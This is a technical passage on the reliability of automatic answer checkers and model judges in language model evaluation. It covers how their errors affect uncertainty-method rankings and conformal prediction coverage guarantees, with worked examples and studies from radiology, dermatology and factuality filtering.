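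An answer checker's results depend heavily on its settings. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of answer checkers, describes an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. In the same audit, one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger, an error no human would make. On general science questions, where answers are less uniform, the average recall of rule-based checkers fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

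Even on multiple-choice questions, exact match can reject a correct answer if the model writes out the option's text instead of its letter. *General-Reasoner* (2025) mentions this problem in a comparison across many subjects, where a mathematics checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted. The checker did worst on lists and free text. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) uses a model judge even for letters and numbers, citing a comparison with 1,200 human labels. A developer who prefers exact match can avoid most of these errors by telling the model how to format its final answer and reading a sample of the rejected answers.

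### Shared words and similar embeddings

Similarity rules accept more paraphrases than exact match, but they also accept false answers that resemble the reference. One word can reverse an answer's meaning but barely change its score. "The wall did fall in 1989" and "The wall did not fall in 1989" have an F1 of 0.91. Bulian and colleagues give a real example from a complexity theory question, in which the false answer "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP".

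F1 scores for names can be too high or too low. "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams" have an F1 of 0.8 even though they were different American presidents, while "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" have an F1 of 0 even though both names refer to the same president.

Embeddings can recognise that "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" are related even though they share no words. But an embedding model learns partly from the contexts in which texts appear, so it tends to place a date close to the following day's date and a statement close to its negation. Bulian and colleagues compared several rules with human ratings on pairs that exact match had rejected:

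| Rule | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| BERTScore (compares embeddings word by word), tuned cut-off | 70.9% |
| F1, cut-off of 0.5 | 76.0% |
| F1, tuned cut-off | 82.9% |
| BEM (a small model trained on the human ratings) | 89.7% |

Exact match rejects every pair in this test, so its 54.7% accuracy is the share of pairs that the raters rejected. BERTScore was less accurate than counting shared words, even with a tuned cut-off. BEM did better because it was trained on examples of what people accept.

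Tuning the cut-off for F1 gained seven points here, and other studies also found that the choice of cut-off matters. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between F1 and human verdicts was 0.45 with a cut-off of 0.3 but 0.24 with a cut-off of 0.8. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. With some cut-offs, automatic scores agreed with these ratings no better than chance, and the best cut-off for ROUGE-L and for embedding similarity varied between datasets.

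Answer length explains part of this. With $L$ for the length of the longest shared word sequence, and $r$ and $a$ for the lengths of the reference and the answer, the usual F1 version of ROUGE-L is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{r + a}.$$

If the reference is "9 November 1989", the correct twelve-word answer "The Berlin Wall came down on the night of 9 November 1989" scores $6/15 = 0.40$, while the false answer "8 November 1989" scores 0.67. Any cut-off low enough to accept the correct sentence also accepts the false date. ROUGE-L recall, which is $L/r$, gives the correct sentence a perfect score regardless of its length, but a model could raise its recall by listing many dates in one answer.

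### Model judges without a reference answer

Mouzouni tested a common way of using model judges. GPT-4.1 saw a question and one sampled answer, without a reference, and scored the answer in a single call. A score of at least 0.5 counted as approval. Mouzouni then compared these verdicts with the answer keys or, for HumanEval, with unit tests. The last column of this table follows from the other published figures:

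| Model and benchmark | Answers the judge approved | Answers that were correct | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 98.6% | 93.6% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU | 96.2% | 78.8% | 86% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, HumanEval | 91.5% | 64.6% | 93% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, film recommendations | 73.6% | 75.2% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU | 90.0% | 78.6% | 62% | 2% |
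| GPT-4.1-nano, MMLU | 76.6% | 66.6% | 38% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, MMLU | 85.8% | 69.4% | 67% | 6% |
| Mistral Small, MMLU | 83.4% | 72.2% | 50% | 4% |

The judge approved between 38% and 94% of wrong answers. For GPT-4.1's own answers, its approval rate exceeded true accuracy by 5 points on GSM8K, 17 on MMLU and 27 on HumanEval. The 94% for GSM8K is imprecise because only 32 of the 500 answers were wrong, and the judge approved 30 of them. The judge could not run the HumanEval code, so it could assess only whether the code looked right.

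A judge's approval rate can be close to the true accuracy even when many of its verdicts are wrong. For the film recommendations, the two were within two points of each other, but only because 24 wrong acceptances nearly cancelled out 26 wrong rejections. The judge's verdict matched the answer key on 60% of the questions.

On MMLU, GPT-4.1 approved a larger share of its own wrong answers than of any other model's. A model that gets a fact wrong when answering will probably get it wrong again when judging. The difference doesn't have to come from favouritism, and smaller models' mistakes may just be easier to spot. Repeating the judgement doesn't remove errors of this kind. A majority vote over up to 20 calls changed the approval rate for film recommendations only from 73.6% to 72.8%.

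A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when most answers are correct. On GSM8K, the judge agreed with the answer key 93.0% of the time, although it caught only two of the 32 wrong answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two graders would reach if they approved answers at the same rates as before but independently of each other. Here $p_e = 0.986 \times 0.936 + 0.014 \times 0.064 \approx 0.924$, so kappa is only 0.08. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

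A newer judge model can still disagree with people. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a campus policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2, using the policy text that the assistant had retrieved. Its average correctness score was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people, and agreement was low (kappa = 0.14). The judge had to work out the correct answer from the retrieved text, which may not always have contained it.

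### Model judges with a reference answer

Showing a judge the correct answer can make its grading much more accurate. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested the same judge with and without the correct answer on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. They measured agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the correct answer.

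Whether the judge has a reference answer explains most of the apparent conflict with Mouzouni's findings. Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether an answer is true, which can be as hard as answering the question. With one, it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which it can do even if it would have answered the question wrongly itself.

Chandak and colleagues also graded answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two harder sets of questions on academic subjects. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded without reference answers, over 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. With references, recent large models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did.

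The questions in this test favoured matching, because Chandak and colleagues kept only those that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without the multiple-choice options. This filter removed more than half of the questions. They did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the judge by giving vague answers or listing several. Comparing answers with a reference also suits some tasks poorly. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking the answer directly is easier than comparing it with one particular graph.

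Other recent studies of judges with references report somewhat lower agreement:

- In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, the judge matched human labels on 92.7% of 300 answers.
- In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, it matched 96.5% of one person's labels on 200 free-form answers to medical questions. That person was not a medical expert.
- In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the judge saw both a correct and an incorrect answer for comparison. It agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of answers and with another on 86.0%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 95.7%.
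- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, it agreed with people 88.3% of the time.

The legal judge was too strict. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. This means it rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, and accepted 3% of the answers that people rejected. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the reference but less specific.

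Incomplete lists can cause the opposite error. In the study by Ho and colleagues, one reference answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". The judge accepted "hip hop artist", but the human grader rejected it. The judge's correlation with human verdicts was 0.90 for numbers but only 0.35 for occupations, though the occupation figure comes from only 72 answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes the same leniency in OpenAI's o3, which gave credit for partly correct sets of solutions to mathematics problems.

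A reference also seems to reduce favouritism. Ho and colleagues looked for cases in which a model accepted its own answer while all six other judges rejected it. Such cases made up less than 1% of the answers that failed exact match for three of the four models, and 5.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Even an imperfect reference answer can make a judge model more accurate. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests judges that choose the better of two responses. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy as a judge rose from 80.3% to 83.4% when it was given references written by Tulu 2 7B, a much smaller model.

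Model judges given a reference answer were less reliable a few years ago. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, 47 of InstructGPT's answers were wrong and contained claims the annotators could not support. When asked to judge these answers against the reference, InstructGPT accepted 30 and GPT-4 accepted nine. Old results about model judges, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about current judges.

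### How often people disagree with each other

Human raters also disagree with each other, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a scoring rule's errors. Two randomly chosen raters in the study by Bulian and colleagues agreed on 92% of answers. The two annotators in the study by Kamalloo's team disagreed on 13.6% of answers to NQ-Open, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. They disagreed on 8.0% of answers to another dataset, whose makers had removed ambiguous and outdated questions.

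Disagreement can be much larger when the answer is an essay. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar examination answer that three examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached the correct conclusion but did not name the decisive section of the law. Three model judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6 points. Their greater consistency doesn't show that their scores were right, because the examiners disagreed about how much the omission mattered.

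A single human label hides such disagreements. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that when several ratings of an answer are defensible, choosing a judge by its agreement with one combined label can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. Labels can also be wrong. *AutoVerifier* (2026) examines 80 cases in which an automatic checker still disagreed with the dataset's labels after improvements. The problem was the annotation or an ambiguity in 53 cases and the checker in only 27. Once a judge agrees with people about 95% of the time, someone needs to read the remaining disagreements before counting them as the judge's errors.

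### Why scoring errors change the ranking of uncertainty methods

Researchers also use acceptance rules to compare measures of a model's uncertainty. They often do this with AUROC, which Azizi used in the encoder experiment. Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods using seven scoring rules, four models and four datasets. Changing only the scoring rule changed which methods ranked best.

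Random scoring errors would not have this effect. Let $a$ be the share of accepted answers that are really correct and $b$ the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. If, among answers that are equally correct, the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty measure, the formula in Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

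With $a = b = 0.9$, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both methods look worse, but the better one stays ahead. Apart from sampling noise, the order stays the same as long as $a + b$ is greater than 1.

The ranking of uncertainty measures can change when the scoring errors and an uncertainty measure depend on the same property, such as length. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 60% of each are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so using it as the uncertainty measure gives a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the scoring rule rejects half of the correct long answers. Two thirds of the accepted answers are short, while 64% of the rejected ones are long. Counting ties as half, the measured AUROC is 0.65, even though length does not predict correctness.

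Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone competed well with dedicated uncertainty methods when answers were scored by shared words or embeddings, but came last when language models judged them. One popular method, the negative probability of the whole answer, benefits from the same bias because it assigns higher uncertainty to longer answers. ROUGE-L also penalises long answers, so high uncertainty appears to coincide with bad answers. The prompt asked for complete sentences while most reference answers were short, which probably strengthened the effect.

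Nonconformity scores are also uncertainty measures, so comparisons of conformal methods can have the same problem. A score based on the probability of the full text may produce smaller sets under ROUGE-L partly because the score and ROUGE-L both favour short answers.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language-model judges that are given reference answers, which had the least length bias and agreed most closely with the human ratings. But they warn against using the same model to judge answers and to estimate uncertainty. If the model assigns high confidence to a false answer and also marks it correct, its uncertainty estimates will look better than they are.

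## From automatic labels to a guarantee about human judgement

When a developer calibrates on labels from an automatic rule, coverage as judged by people depends on whether the rule's errors are wrong rejections or wrong acceptances. Wrong rejections tend to raise the threshold and enlarge the sets, as happens with exact match. Wrong acceptances tend to have the opposite effect.

Suppose that a person reading a model's ranked answers would find the first acceptable one in first place for 70% of questions, in second place for 22% and in third place for 8%. With a 90% target and a very large calibration set, three sources of labels would give these results:

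| Source of the labels | First accepted answer in place 1, 2, 3 | Answers returned | Coverage by those labels | Coverage by human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70%, 22%, 8% | 2 | 92% | 92% |
| A strict rule | 60%, 22%, 18% | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| A lenient rule | 92%, 6%, 2% | 1 | 92% | 70% |

The strict rule wrongly rejects the top answer to a tenth of the questions. Users get one more answer than they need, but coverage still meets the target. The lenient rule wrongly accepts the top answer to 22% of the questions, which is 73% of those where the top answer is wrong. This 73% rate is well within the 38% to 94% range that Mouzouni measured for judges without reference answers. The lenient rule's sets are the smallest of the three and appear to meet the target, but people would find an acceptable answer in only 70% of them.

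### When noisy labels make the sets too large

Most of the theory concerns classification, where each item has one true class from a fixed list and the recorded label is sometimes wrong. Statisticians call these errors label noise. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, give a simple condition under which noise is harmless. Let $S$ be the score of an item's true label and $\tilde S$ the score of its recorded label. If

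$$P(\tilde S \le t) \le P(S \le t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

then sets calibrated on the recorded labels cover the true label at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. Under this condition the recorded labels tend to have higher scores than the true ones, so the threshold is at least as high as it should be.

The condition often holds for images. Einbinder and colleagues used a dataset in which about 50 people had labelled each picture, and treated the majority vote as the truth. They calibrated on the labels of a single annotator, who differed from the majority on about 5% of the pictures. With a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

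A short calculation shows why. Suppose that for a share $\beta$ of the items, annotators pick a label at random from all $K$ classes. A random label lands in a prediction set with a probability equal to the share of classes that the set contains, so

$$\text{coverage of recorded labels} = (1-\beta) \times \text{coverage of true labels} + \beta \times \frac{\text{average set size}}{K}.$$

With ten classes, $\beta = 0.1$, an average set size of 2 and 90% coverage of the recorded labels, coverage of the true labels is $(0.9 - 0.02)/0.9$, or 97.8%. The model usually assigns low probability to random labels, so the sets have to be large to include enough of them.

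Random errors have the same effect when the task is to decide whether to trust a language model's judgement. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a method that lets a judge model choose the better of two responses only when it is confident enough to keep its error rate below a limit. The experiment randomly reversed up to 20% of the human preference labels in the calibration set and left the test labels clean. Across four judge models and three benchmarks, the error rate stayed below its 10% limit and fell as the noise increased. But the judges also abstained more often, and with 20% noise many answered almost nothing.

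### When they make the sets too small

Label errors reduce coverage when they favour answers to which the model already gives high probability. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), the earlier version of the Einbinder paper, includes a simulation with ten classes and 5% wrong labels. When the errors were spread evenly over the classes, coverage rose from 90% to about 94%. When items from the rarest classes were relabelled as the most common class, coverage fell below the target. A model tends to give the common class a high probability, so the wrong label gets a low score and lowers the threshold. The paper notes that this kind of error is not unusual in medicine, where an annotator may mark a rare abnormal case as normal.

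Einbinder and colleagues prove that whenever noise changes the distribution of the labels, some score function has lower coverage with the noisy labels than with clean ones. They still expect conformal prediction to work without modification in most practical settings.

That optimism probably doesn't extend to language models that judge answers without a reference. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the answering model will tend to approve that model's most frequent wrong answers, which have the lowest scores. These errors are more like relabelling rare classes as the common one than like random noise. Exact match causes fewer problems of this kind because its errors are mostly rejections of correct answers.

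Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, measure the effect in either direction. They calibrate a separate threshold for each class. Let $F_k(t)$ be the share of items truly in class $k$ whose score for that class is at most $t$, and let $\tilde F_k(t)$ be the same share among items labelled $k$. The difference,

$$\Delta_k(t) = F_k(t) - \tilde F_k(t),$$

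is the coverage inflation factor. Coverage for class $k$ is at least $1-\alpha$ plus the expected value of $\Delta_k$ at the threshold, and if no scores are equal it is at most $1/(n_k+1)$ above that, where $n_k$ is the number of calibration items labelled $k$. A positive factor means that the sets are larger than necessary, and a negative one means that coverage may miss the target. This holds for any kind of label error, but $F_k$ depends on the true labels, which the developer doesn't have.

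### What a correction must know

The crudest correction needs only an upper limit on how often the labels are wrong. Sets calibrated on recorded labels cover a new item's recorded label at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of these labels are wrong, the sets cover the true label at least $1-\alpha-\varepsilon$ of the time. If up to 5% of labels are wrong, a developer who wants 90% coverage of true labels can aim for 95% coverage of recorded labels. Einbinder and colleagues discuss a related correction based on the distance between the clean and noisy distributions, but warn that this distance is hard to estimate without clean labels.

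A sharper correction needs to know which classes annotators confuse and how often. Sesia and colleagues use a table of the probabilities that an item with a given label truly belongs to each class. Suppose that 90% of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and 90% of those labelled "dog" show dogs. At the threshold for cats, 90% of the pictures labelled "cat" pass, as do 30% of those labelled "dog". If $c$ is the share of real cats that pass and $d$ the share of real dogs, then

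$$0.9c + 0.1d = 0.9, \qquad 0.1c + 0.9d = 0.3,$$

which gives $c = 97.5\%$ and $d = 22.5\%$. The inflation factor is 7.5 points, so the developer can lower the threshold until $c$ is close to 90%. The full method adds a safety margin for estimation errors, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. It also has a version for developers who know only a range for the confusion probabilities.

These equations assume that an annotator's errors depend only on the picture's true class. If annotators mainly mislabel cats that look like dogs, the mislabeled cats have unusual scores and the calculation fails.

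Later corrections rely on similar assumptions. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (2024) assumes that label errors are spread evenly over the classes, at a rate that is known or estimated from the noisy data. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) also assumes evenly spread errors, at a known rate, for data arriving in a stream. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) allows a general confusion table, but still assumes that errors don't depend on the image once the true class is fixed. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that no available safety margin for small calibration sets is effective with a general table.

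Developers know the exact error rate when they add the errors themselves. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) covers one such case, where random changes to the labels protect people's privacy. Otherwise, somebody has to estimate the rate by comparing noisy labels with clean ones. In *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026) build on methods that use privileged information, meaning extra facts available for the calibration data but not for new cases. An annotator's level of expertise could be one such fact.

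Free text fits these assumptions poorly. The method would require the judge to be wrong equally often on frequent and rare answers, and on easy and hard questions. The confusion table would be small, because a judge's verdicts have only two values, but estimating it would still take human labels, which the developer could use more directly.

### Questions on which experts disagree

The theory so far assumes that each item has one true label. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) studies skin conditions, where dermatologists often disagree and more opinions may not resolve the disagreement. The dataset had 1,949 test cases and 419 possible conditions. For each case, several dermatologists each ranked the conditions they found plausible, and a formula turned their rankings into condition weights that add up to 1.

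The usual practice is to use only the highest-weighted condition as the label. Stutz and colleagues calibrated on these labels with a target of 73%, then measured coverage by the total weight of the conditions in each set. For a case weighted 0.6 for eczema and 0.4 for psoriasis, a set containing only eczema has a coverage of 0.6 by this measure and 1 under the usual practice. Average coverage was 62%, 11 points below the target. The sets could leave out serious conditions, such as melanoma, that dermatologists had listed.

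Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws labels at random according to the weights. In the example, each draw has a 60% chance of giving eczema and a 40% chance of giving psoriasis. With ten draws per calibration case, coverage reached 73% on average, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

With one draw per case, the usual guarantee of $1-\alpha$ applies. With several draws, each calibration case appears more than once while the new case appears once, which breaks exchangeability. Stutz and colleagues can then prove coverage of only $1-2\alpha$, or 46% for a 73% target, although the coverage they measured stayed close to $1-\alpha$. A version that sets aside more of the calibration data restores a guarantee close to $1-\alpha$. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses the same problem with e-values, an alternative to the p-values that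 Stutz and colleagues average.

The dermatology result differs from the result for images, where disagreement raised coverage from 90% to 93%, because the two used different labels for calibration. One annotator's labels vary more than a majority vote, so sets calibrated on them are larger than needed to cover the majority label. Calibrating on the majority vote removes this variation, so the sets are too small to cover individual opinions.

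Suppose 60% of people would accept a bare "1989" as the answer to the Berlin Wall question. A majority vote would record it as acceptable, so a set containing only "1989" would count as covered even though 40% of people would reject it. A developer could instead choose one rater at random for each calibration question and have that person grade all the candidate answers. The guarantee would then apply to the judgement of a randomly chosen rater, as long as the raters for new questions come from the same group as the calibration raters.

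### Chest X-ray reports judged by radiologists

*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic acceptance rules with expert judgement and then tests how the choice of rule affects coverage. It uses one chest X-ray study from each of 293 patients. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, wrote ten reports for each study from the images and the reason for the examination.

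Two radiologists graded the reports for 97 of these studies (970 reports) against the images. Their criteria, called CLARITY, divide the possible findings into 12 categories, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. For each category, the radiologists recorded whether it was relevant to the patient's care and whether the report got it right, got it wrong or didn't mention it. A report was admissible if it got every relevant category right, as 39.4% of the generated reports did.

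The radiologists also graded the original reports, which automatic rules use as references, and found 30 of the 97 inadmissible. When a reference is faulty, a rule can penalise a new report for including a correct finding that the original radiologist omitted.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared 14 automatic metrics with the radiologists' verdicts. For each imaging study they averaged the metric and the share of admissible reports over the ten reports, then computed Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. These are five of the results:

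| Metric | What it compares | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | clinically significant errors, counted by a language model | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| BERTScore | word embeddings | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| RadGraph F1 | clinical terms and the relations between them | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | shared word sequences | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert F1 | findings that a labelling model marks as present | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

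The negative correlation for CheXbert is not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that higher scores go with worse reports. But the interval rules out even a modest positive correlation, and earlier conformal work on X-ray reports, including that of Quach and colleagues, used CheXbert labels to decide which reports were acceptable. CheXbert F1 also treats all findings alike, so missing a collapsed lung lowers the score as much as inventing a minor change to a bone.

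GREEN's correlation of 0.700 doesn't make it a good acceptance rule either. The correlation uses averages over ten reports, so it shows that GREEN can identify X-rays for which the model tends to write good reports. An acceptance rule also has to distinguish good from bad reports on the same X-ray, and the averages can't show whether GREEN does this. Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested only CheXbert as an acceptance rule.

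### What happened to coverage

For the conformal experiment, Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated on the 196 imaging studies without radiologist labels and tested on the 97 that had them. Requiring identical CheXbert labels left too few acceptable reports, so they accepted any report with a CheXbert F1 of at least 0.4. They tested the method of Quach and colleagues and a newer one, SCOPE-Gen (unrelated to *SCOPE*), each with two scores.

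With a 70% target, SCOPE-Gen's sets contained an admissible report for 67% and 68% of the X-rays and averaged 5.00 and 4.70 reports. The method of Quach and colleagues reached 75% and 76%, but only by returning an average of 9.59 and 9.91 of the ten reports. All ten reports together contained an admissible one for only 77% of the X-rays, so a 70% target left little room for selection.

The shortfall in SCOPE-Gen's coverage is too small to interpret. Coverage of 67% or 68% means 65 or 66 covered X-rays out of 97, when 68 would have met the target. If true coverage were exactly 70%, the standard error with 97 cases would be

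$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{97}} \approx 4.7 \text{ percentage points},$$

so a result two or three points low would be unremarkable. The luck of the calibration set adds another 3.3 points of variation. Reducing the standard error from the test cases alone to one point would take about 2,100 cases, and this was a single split of the data.

It may seem odd that a rule unrelated to the radiologists' verdicts came so close to the target. The explanation is probably in how SCOPE-Gen works with one of its scores, the number of reports in the set. The average sizes with this score are all whole numbers, which suggests that every X-ray received the same number of reports. CheXbert then had no influence on which reports the sets contained, only on how many. The results for this score with different CheXbert cut-offs support this:

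| CheXbert F1 needed | 55% target: reports, radiologist coverage | 70% target: reports, radiologist coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.00, 53% | 5.00, 67% |
| 0.5 | 3.00, 60% | 7.00, 71% |
| 0.6 | 6.00, 70% | no finite set |

For the same 55% target, coverage as judged by radiologists ranged from 53% to 70%, depending on the cut-off. The cut-off of 0.4 came close to the target because it happened to require about as many reports as the radiologists' criteria would have. The calibration does not ensure that the same would happen with another model or hospital.

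Calibrating on the radiologists' labels worked, but required more reports per set. Over 100 random splits into 77 calibration and 20 test X-rays, SCOPE-Gen with the same score averaged 73% coverage and 8.63 reports per set. Coverage increases slowly after the sixth report, so a few difficult X-rays in the calibration set can push the threshold close to ten. The method of Quach and colleagues, which requires more certainty before accepting a threshold, produced a usable one in only three to six of the 100 splits.

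The study is therefore strong evidence that CheXbert F1 can't substitute for a radiologist, but it only weakly indicates how far coverage falls when a developer uses it that way. The radiologists also labelled the 97 cases they had time to complete, not a random sample, and all the reports came from one model.

### Long answers and the people who label their claims

A long answer usually contains many claims, and a set of ten long answers is tedious to read. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes returning one answer and removing its doubtful claims until the rest is probably true. GPT-4 writes the answer and splits it into separate claims. A scoring function rates confidence in each claim, for example by counting how many of five newly sampled answers also contain it. The method removes every claim that scores below a threshold, and GPT-4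 merges the others into a shorter answer.

Suppose that an answer about the Berlin Wall makes these claims:

| Claim | True? | New answers that contain it, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| The wall fell in 1989 | yes | 5 |
| It fell on 9 November | yes | 4 |
| It was about 155 km long | yes | 3 |
| Ronald Reagan was US president at the time | no | 2 |
| It had stood for 28 years | yes | 1 |

The threshold must be at least 3 to exclude the false claim, which also removes the true claim about the 28 years. The answer's calibration score is therefore 3, the lowest threshold at and above which every remaining claim is supported. If a new answer is filtered at a threshold set from these scores in the usual way, the filtered answer has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ of containing no unsupported claims.

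This is still a form of coverage. Mohri and Hashimoto treat a shortened answer as the set of all statements that imply it. The set for "The wall fell in 1989" includes "The wall fell on 9 November 1989", and removing details makes the set larger. The answer is correct if its set contains the full truth. An answer with no claims left is always correct, so the guarantee does not ensure that answers are useful.

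In their experiments, the share of GPT-4 answers without any unsupported claim rose from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions from Natural Questions, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while most claims remained.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowdworkers' labels from earlier studies. They used Google to check the claims in 50 answers per dataset, marked each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the factual and subjective ones as supported. The guarantee is therefore about their judgement under that definition. With so few answers, measured correctness had a standard deviation of about nine points across random splits.

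Later work used far more data but replaced the human labels with labels from language models. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, generated 8,516 biographies with GPT-3.5-Turbo and had a language model check each claim against passages from Wikipedia. For medical questions, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo both to write the answers and to label whether a reference response supported each claim. Some of the references were themselves written by language models, and others by physicians. The formal guarantee for these medical answers is therefore that GPT-3.5-Turbo would label no claim as unsupported, which does not ensure that the claims are correct.

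Meeting strict guarantees also meant removing much of the text. With a 90% target on the medical questions, filtering by the frequency score kept an average of 24% of the claims, and using a score tuned to keep more raised this to 39%. Cherian and colleagues also let the stated probability of a fully supported answer vary with the question. It was between 50% and 85% when they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims.

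Label errors matter more for long answers because every remaining claim has to be true. If all ten claims in a filtered answer are labelled true, but each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the probability that all ten are true is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. A 90% guarantee based on the labels would then fall to about 81% when judged by a careful reader. Real errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the drop smaller.

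### Calibrating on human labels

The most direct remedy is to have people label the calibration questions. The rank argument then gives a guarantee about their verdicts without any assumption about an automatic judge's errors. The questions must still resemble those users will ask, and what the guarantee means depends partly on the raters' instructions.

This can take less work than it sounds. When the score is a rank, a person only has to read each question's answers from the top until one is acceptable. In the example at the start of this section, that takes an average of $0.70 \times 1 + 0.22 \times 2 + 0.08 \times 3 = 1.38$ answers per question, or about 140 for 100 questions. Raters have more to read when the model often fails, because they must read every candidate before recording a miss.

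A developer can still use an automatic judge's verdicts in the nonconformity score, to rank the candidates, and keep the human labels for setting the threshold. A poor judge then makes the sets larger but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, provided that the developer fixes the score before seeing the calibration labels.

### Auditing the sets

The alternative is to calibrate on automatic labels and have people check a random sample of the resulting sets. The sample provides an estimate of the share of sets that are covered under the automatic rule but not under human judgement. By the identity for two acceptance rules, coverage under human judgement is at least coverage under the automatic rule minus that share.

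Suppose that people check 200 randomly chosen sets and find 10 that the rule counted as covered but that contain no answer they would accept. The observed disagreement rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher. An upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ for which so few disagreements would occur only 5% of the time:

$$P(\text{Binomial}(200, p) \le 10) = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx 8.3\%.$$

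If the rule's coverage is at least 90%, human coverage is therefore at least $90\% - 8.3\% = 81.7\%$. Other results of the audit would give different limits:

| Sets checked | Disagreements | Upper bound on the rate | Human coverage is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% | 88.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 8.3% | 81.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.3% | 83.7% |

The calculation assumes that the rule has 90% coverage, but an individual threshold may fall short of it. The developer can instead use a stricter threshold that reaches 90% with 97.5% confidence, such as the 95th lowest of 99 calibration scores, and audit the sets it produces. The bound on disagreements must then also hold with 97.5% confidence, which raises it to 9.0%. The chance that either step fails is at most 5%, so human coverage is at least 81% with at least 95% confidence.

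The audit sample has to come from all the sets, including those that the rule counts as misses. If people check only the sets that the rule counts as covered, the disagreement rate applies to only about 90% of the sets. If the rule uses reference answers, the audited questions need them too, so the audit usually uses held-out benchmark questions. A later change to the threshold, the model or the rule requires a new audit, because the disagreement rate may change.

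Checking the rule's misses can recover some of the lost coverage. Suppose the rule counts 180 of the 200 sets as covered, people reject 10 of these, and they find an acceptable answer in 5 of the other 20. Human coverage in the sample is then 175 out of 200, or 87.5%. Because people judge every set, this estimate doesn't need the rule, so it also works for questions from real users that have no reference answers.

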